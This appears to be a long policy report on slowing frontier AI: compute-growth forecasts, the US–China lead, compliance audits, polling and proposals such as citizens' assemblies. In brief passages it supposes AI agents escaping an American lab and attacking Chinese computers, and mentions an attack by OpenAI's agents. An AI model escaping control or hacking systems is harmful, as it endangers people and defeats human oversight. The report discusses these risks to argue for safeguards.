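where g is the growth rate of the time horizon and c is the growth rate of research compute. The term γ measures how much the time horizon gains from training compute, and λ/β measures how much methods gain from experiments. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 and 0.95, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, so does g.

Suppose AI needs six more doublings of its time horizon to reach some milestone. At seven months per doubling, the rate the researchers started from, that takes three and a half years. If compute growth halves at the beginning, it takes seven years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth happens at the slower rate.

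The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the earlier trend implied.

The evidence for the formula is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the formula predicts, but the gains levelled off a little for the largest models. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, and halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45%.

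More seriously, the model rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which suggests that the dates Whitfill and colleagues forecast are too late.

If compute is the bottleneck, a lasting limit on its growth could delay AI by years, but a waiting period would achieve almost nothing because researchers' speed would hardly matter. A waiting period matters more if AI researchers are driving progress. A government that doesn't know which is true has good reason to use both measures.

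### The time people want

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not buy that much time. His waiting period would buy three and a half to five months before AI could do most white-collar work. A 15% cap might buy about a year.

Plan A's decade of extra time would require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by itself, while an agreement could provide years or even decades.

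Five months is too short for most of the adaptation described earlier. Even the American rules for genetic engineering took almost two years after biologists called for a moratorium. A year's delay might let a legislature pass a law it had already drafted.

A delay also may not slow the transition itself. If AI starts spreading through the economy five months later but still takes about four years to do so, as in Levy Yeyati's faster case, nearly as many people will be waiting to retrain at the peak, unless colleges have used those months to add places. To shorten the queues, a government also has to slow adoption or keep AI improving more slowly throughout the transition.

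### How far behind China is

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead in capability at four to eight months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public closed models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer.

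Chinese companies also owe some of their progress to American ones. They can copy published methods, steal secret ones, or train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

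The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped improving their models, China would take about a year to catch up. If the American lead is four to eight months, this implies that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that an American slowdown would slow China too.

China also has much less compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. That advantage depends partly on American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Since 19 November, the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot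 expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to computing power in such data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

### What China and the United States have agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, only because Trump dislikes the term AI and has renamed it.

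China and the US agreed to an AI dialogue and a communication channel, but neither commitment requires anyone to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's position is compatible with a slowdown, but Chinese officials could also satisfy it by regulating how companies use AI. The announcement from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), mentions only the dialogue and the channel.

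The channel could still be useful. Before the summit, economic officials from both countries discussed giving each other early warning of threats from AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, the United States could explain that it was an accident before China treated it as an act of war. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

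An agreement to slow down would require far more trust than the warning system. Mistrust, competition and accusations that China steals AI are obstacles even to that system, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

Chip controls further complicate the diplomacy. Amodei wants to keep them while the United States seeks China's cooperation, because the controls make it safer for American companies to slow down. But Chinese leaders may see little reason to join a slowdown that leaves their country with a ninth of America's compute.

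### Checking whether companies and countries comply

Companies and governments need to know whether their rivals are complying. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips depends on audited reports of how companies use their compute. Even a waiting period requires these reports, because without them a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

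Dean and Larsen's website for their proposal describes how such reports might work. A company would log every job on its chips and classify it by whether it helped make AI more capable. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe a random sample of about 30 projects not classified as capability research. An independent auditor would check the results.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could rent chips elsewhere, or label capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. The cap would still slow the company considerably, but less than planned.

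To enforce a waiting period, annawang suggests that companies send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model. The wait would start on the date the fingerprint was sent, so a company couldn't later pretend that the model was older. The auditor would still have to check that nobody used the model before the wait ended.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could begin regulating its own companies with almost no preparation. The simplest rule would require them to use all their compute to serve customers for a while, which would amount to a pause. Auditors would have little to interpret, although companies might save up data for later training.

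Checking whether another country is complying is harder, because its government could tamper with monitoring equipment or build secret data centres. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop hardware that can verify what a data centre is doing, including devices that monitor its network and modifications that let chips run models for customers but not train them. Without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily to reassure the other.

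### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

The worry that China would overtake the United States is reasonable because the American lead is short. If a cap delayed American AI by a year and China kept its present speed, Chinese companies would move ahead within months. They would take longer if their progress depended on copying American companies, but nobody has tested this. China might also respond by investing more and pooling its compute in one project, while American companies kept theirs separate. And if export controls failed during a slowdown, the United States would lose much of the advantage that made slowing down feasible. Parrack considers all these possibilities.

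Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States has a large enough lead in compute, several years, to slow down. One leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could therefore use part of its lead to work on safety and catch up later. The United States would also be able to run far more AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for companies and the military.

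Racing also puts the American lead at risk. If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after an American company finishes it, the company gains little by finishing early. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both argue that companies should use a slowdown to improve their security, and the AI Futures Project thinks this could even lengthen the American lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. Accidents also delay companies. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

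Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a small lead in models is as decisive as Amodei suggests, because a country's strength also depends on its factories, energy, alliances and how well it uses the AI it has. These other strengths matter most if AI's effects arrive slowly. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it soon became powerful enough to outweigh them.

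These arguments suggest that the United States could slow AI briefly without losing its lead over China. A 60–90 day waiting period would delay AI by less than most estimates of that lead, and the government could relax it if China came close to catching up. A one-year cap would be riskier, since it might use up the entire lead. A longer slowdown would require the United States to get China's agreement or accept falling behind.

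A slowdown meant to give society time to adapt could fail even if the United States kept its military advantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, is free to download, and a later Chinese model might overtake the public American ones. American employers could then use it to replace staff, whatever limits American developers had accepted. Congress could restrict how employers use such a model, but it could not delay its release without China's help.

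## Whether political support for a slowdown exists

The United States could probably slow AI briefly without losing its lead over China, but Congress or the president would have to order it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. They agree less about what to do, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked American adults whether AI in their country "is developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or moving at about the right pace. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% chose too fast and only 8% not fast enough. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares this with four other national polls, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly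 two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) adds a sixth:

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether Americans are taking up AI too fast, too slowly or at a suitable speed | 59% too quickly |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly |
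| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% stop or slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
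| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, but CBS found 55% support and Quinnipiac found 77%. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to stop or slow down and implied that the delay would be temporary, while the CBS question did neither. The CBS result is therefore a better guide to support for slowing AI in general, while the Quinnipiac result is a better guide to support for a temporary safety pause.

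Some people who think AI is moving too fast may not want companies to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Among Democrats, the figures were 76% and 68%.

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll that found 63% support for a pause on both AI development and the building of data centres. Someone who only wanted to keep a data centre out of their town might therefore have agreed.

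Mentioning a rival country does not seem to reduce support for caution much. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully to manage its risks over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly less than half said this about competing with China. Neither poll mentioned that caution might let China overtake the United States, an argument opponents of a slowdown would make in a campaign.

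Costs change people's answers much more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. A slowdown would have downsides too, such as later cures and lower growth, but neither CBS nor Quinnipiac mentioned them. If $5 a month can turn people against a data centre, a similar cost might turn some of them against a slowdown.

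Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a March poll that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. In the Politico poll, though, only 21% named job loss as their greatest concern, while 29% named higher electricity costs and 24% named blackouts.

The parties have also moved apart. YouGov (2026) found in early June that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, the figures were 82% and 59%, which widened the gap from 5 points to 23. Part of the change may be because the October figures cover only registered voters. Partisan politics may also have contributed, since in September Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Democrats had begun to attack his resistance to regulation.

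### Britain, Europe and China

British opinion looks similar. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 60% would ban the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% would make developers prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Independent researchers have also found strong support for regulation. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 72% of about 3,500 people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it.

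A Eurobarometer survey on AI at work, published in February 2025, covered more than 26,000 people in the European Union. Of these, 62% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, and 84% thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency. People can evidently like a technology and still want rules for it, so support for regulation is weak evidence of support for a slowdown.

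The Chinese public seems much more optimistic about AI than the American public. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reproduces an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Ipsos also did not ask about the speed of AI development. Still, the difference suggests that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow AI than American leaders do.

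### Votes and campaign money

Opinion polls do not show whether people care enough about AI to change their vote. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots before the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. But AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026).

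Neither party had much of an advantage on AI going into the midterms. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. A politician could therefore still gain by taking up the cause, but the midterm results do not show that opposing it loses many votes.

Voters opposed data centres much more clearly. CNBC counted 41 local data-centre measures in ten states, and *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that nearly all went against the industry. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026), opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

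These complaints are local, and a company can meet many of them by paying for its own power or building somewhere else. A voter who rejects a data centre may have no objection to the models a company would train there. If enough places refused, companies would run short of compute and AI would improve more slowly. But that delay would depend on where land and power were scarce, and nobody would be choosing it to give engineers or schools more time.

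Both sides also spent heavily on the campaign. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer judges that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. But it was a strong year for Democrats, so some of the pro-safety candidates might have won without the money.

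### What governments have done

The American government has asked companies to regulate themselves. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

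1. Companies monitor what their frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They also make sure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

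None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company that ignores them faces no legal penalty, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding". But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that making the measures law might eventually make sense.

The accord could help with a later slowdown if companies let auditors see enough, because rivals need a way to check on one another. The administration does not intend the accord to lead to a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made safety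 reviews mandatory.

Other members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the ban would cover existing AI. A law that took away tools people use every week would probably attract much less support than a limit on future models could.

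Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), a priority for the next Congress. This ban would not affect existing products, but it would be stricter than Amodei's waiting period. Legislators would have to decide how much AI can contribute to building better AI before the ban applies.

According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the midterms. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to pass a law over his veto. Democrats could hold hearings and demand documents without his approval. To pass a binding limit on the speed of AI development, they would need him to change his mind or many Republicans to vote against him.

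On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

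Governments could sign all of that without slowing AI development, but the disclosures and checks would help them judge whether a slowdown was needed. China and the United States both belong to the G20. In September, a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. Britain may therefore wait to legislate until other countries agree, and they are in no hurry to do so.

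### What could build or break a coalition

Visible accidents are the most obvious way to build support. Hendrix's *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, written the day after Amodei's first essay, describes a week of headlines about AI-aided weapons and a further attack by OpenAI's agents. Gardels (2026) argues in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* that company leaders alarm people further when they admit the danger.

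The polls show no overall rise in concern, though. In May, before the attack on Hugging Face, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and it found the same share in October. The incidents may have strengthened a view people already held, or they may have worried Democrats while Trump reassured Republicans. If the second explanation is right, another accident might divide the parties further. A slowdown that only one party supports could end when the other party wins an election, as happened in some of the AI Futures Project's war games.

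Job losses could bring people who have no interest in superintelligence into a coalition for slowing AI. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks on the motorway all day and night. The evidence that AI is already destroying jobs is mixed, but this part of the coalition could grow quickly if the losses became obvious. However, a law requiring a human driver would help Theusch more directly than a limit on AI training, and he might lose interest in a slowdown once it passed. People who oppose data centres could also drop out if their electricity bills stopped rising.

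SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) contains a proposal that might lose fewer allies. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, compares AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang wants safe uses such as translation to keep accelerating, and would move compute to them from systems nobody understands. Companies could keep selling useful products, and voters would not have to give anything up. Regulators would still have to decide which systems count as rockets, since the same model can translate letters and help with AI research.

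Investment in AI creates political opposition to a slowdown. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and what they need, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The companies need AI revenue to pay for it. Pension funds and small savers own shares in these companies, so a slowdown that cut share prices would hurt many voters as well as executives. Each year of building gives more suppliers, construction workers and local governments something to lose. Rules that leave companies free to serve customers would reduce this opposition but not remove it, because investors have put in money expecting much better models than today's.

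Even a successful slowdown might lose support. If it prevented a disaster, people would see the delayed products but not the disaster. Voters have a poor record of rewarding prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. The president's party gained votes when the government paid for relief after a disaster but not when it paid for preparation beforehand, even though each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage.

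Ozone protection is a more hopeful precedent. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, argues that firms replaced harmful refrigerants only after the 1987 Montreal Protocol set a date for phasing them out. Tang uses the case to show why voluntary promises are not enough, but the case also suggests how to keep a long restriction popular. Scientists could measure the ozone layer every year, so governments could show people that the treaty was working. Firms also had substitute refrigerants, and customers could still buy refrigerators.

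Voters would have no single measure of whether a slowdown in AI was working. Companies could publish the faults they found and fixed during the delay, and colleges could report how many training places they had added. Voters could use these figures to judge the slowdown, though a long list of fixed faults might persuade some of them that the technology was becoming safe enough to speed up.

### Who should set the pace

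Americans who want AI regulated disagree about who should do it. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The journalist Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the race to build AI that can replace people, and thinks nobody would. The polls support the weaker claim that most people want AI to develop more slowly, but only 12% in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop.

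The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants ordinary people to decide the pace of AI development through a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose the members of such an assembly by lottery to resemble the wider population, and the members hear from experts and discuss the question before making recommendations. Ireland held a citizens' assembly on abortion in 2016–17, and in a 2018 referendum voters approved the change it recommended. France's assembly on climate policy had less success, because the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of its proposals.

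Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that an assembly could help rivals trust one another. Like Carlsmith, they see the race as a stag hunt. To trust the others to slow down too, each side needs a way to check and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators inside the companies could do the checking, but a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict if the companies hire them and decide how much risk is acceptable. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of both companies and national governments.

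In August, Landemore had explained how a worldwide process might work in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would begin with a consultation through chatbots, because AI companies can reach hundreds of millions of people in the same week. The chatbots would ask what people want AI to do and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Smaller online groups would then debate and correct the draft, with AI facilitating. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which the United Nations could convene.

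AI companies have already run public consultations on a smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas the resulting model was less biased than the company's standard one. Meta has held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. These trials show that companies can organise large consultations, but not that a company would accept an answer that cost it money.

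Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that AI summaries can distort their views. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with a values survey in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* proposes letting people trace any AI summary back to the original answers and challenge it. That would help participants catch errors, but it would not bring in people who never took part. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available in mainland China, so the first stage could miss more than a billion people, including those whose government most needs to trust the result.

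Other critics question whether an assembly is the right kind of body. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary groups chosen by lottery and too little on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after it reports, but a slowdown would need lasting support of the kind that unions, parties and campaign groups can provide by pressing a government for years.

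An assembly also cannot easily judge whether a particular model is dangerous. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. An assembly might decide, for example, how much risk or unemployment people will accept in return for faster progress. Regulators would then have to turn that decision into a compute cap or a waiting period without knowing how much time either would gain.

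Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners have cited for decades. She says countries could also deny joint safety research or chips to those that refused to take part. But the United States designs most of the best chips, so other countries could hardly threaten to cut off its supply. Landemore also expects the process leading up to the global assembly to take several years, and a forecaster who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would think that too late.
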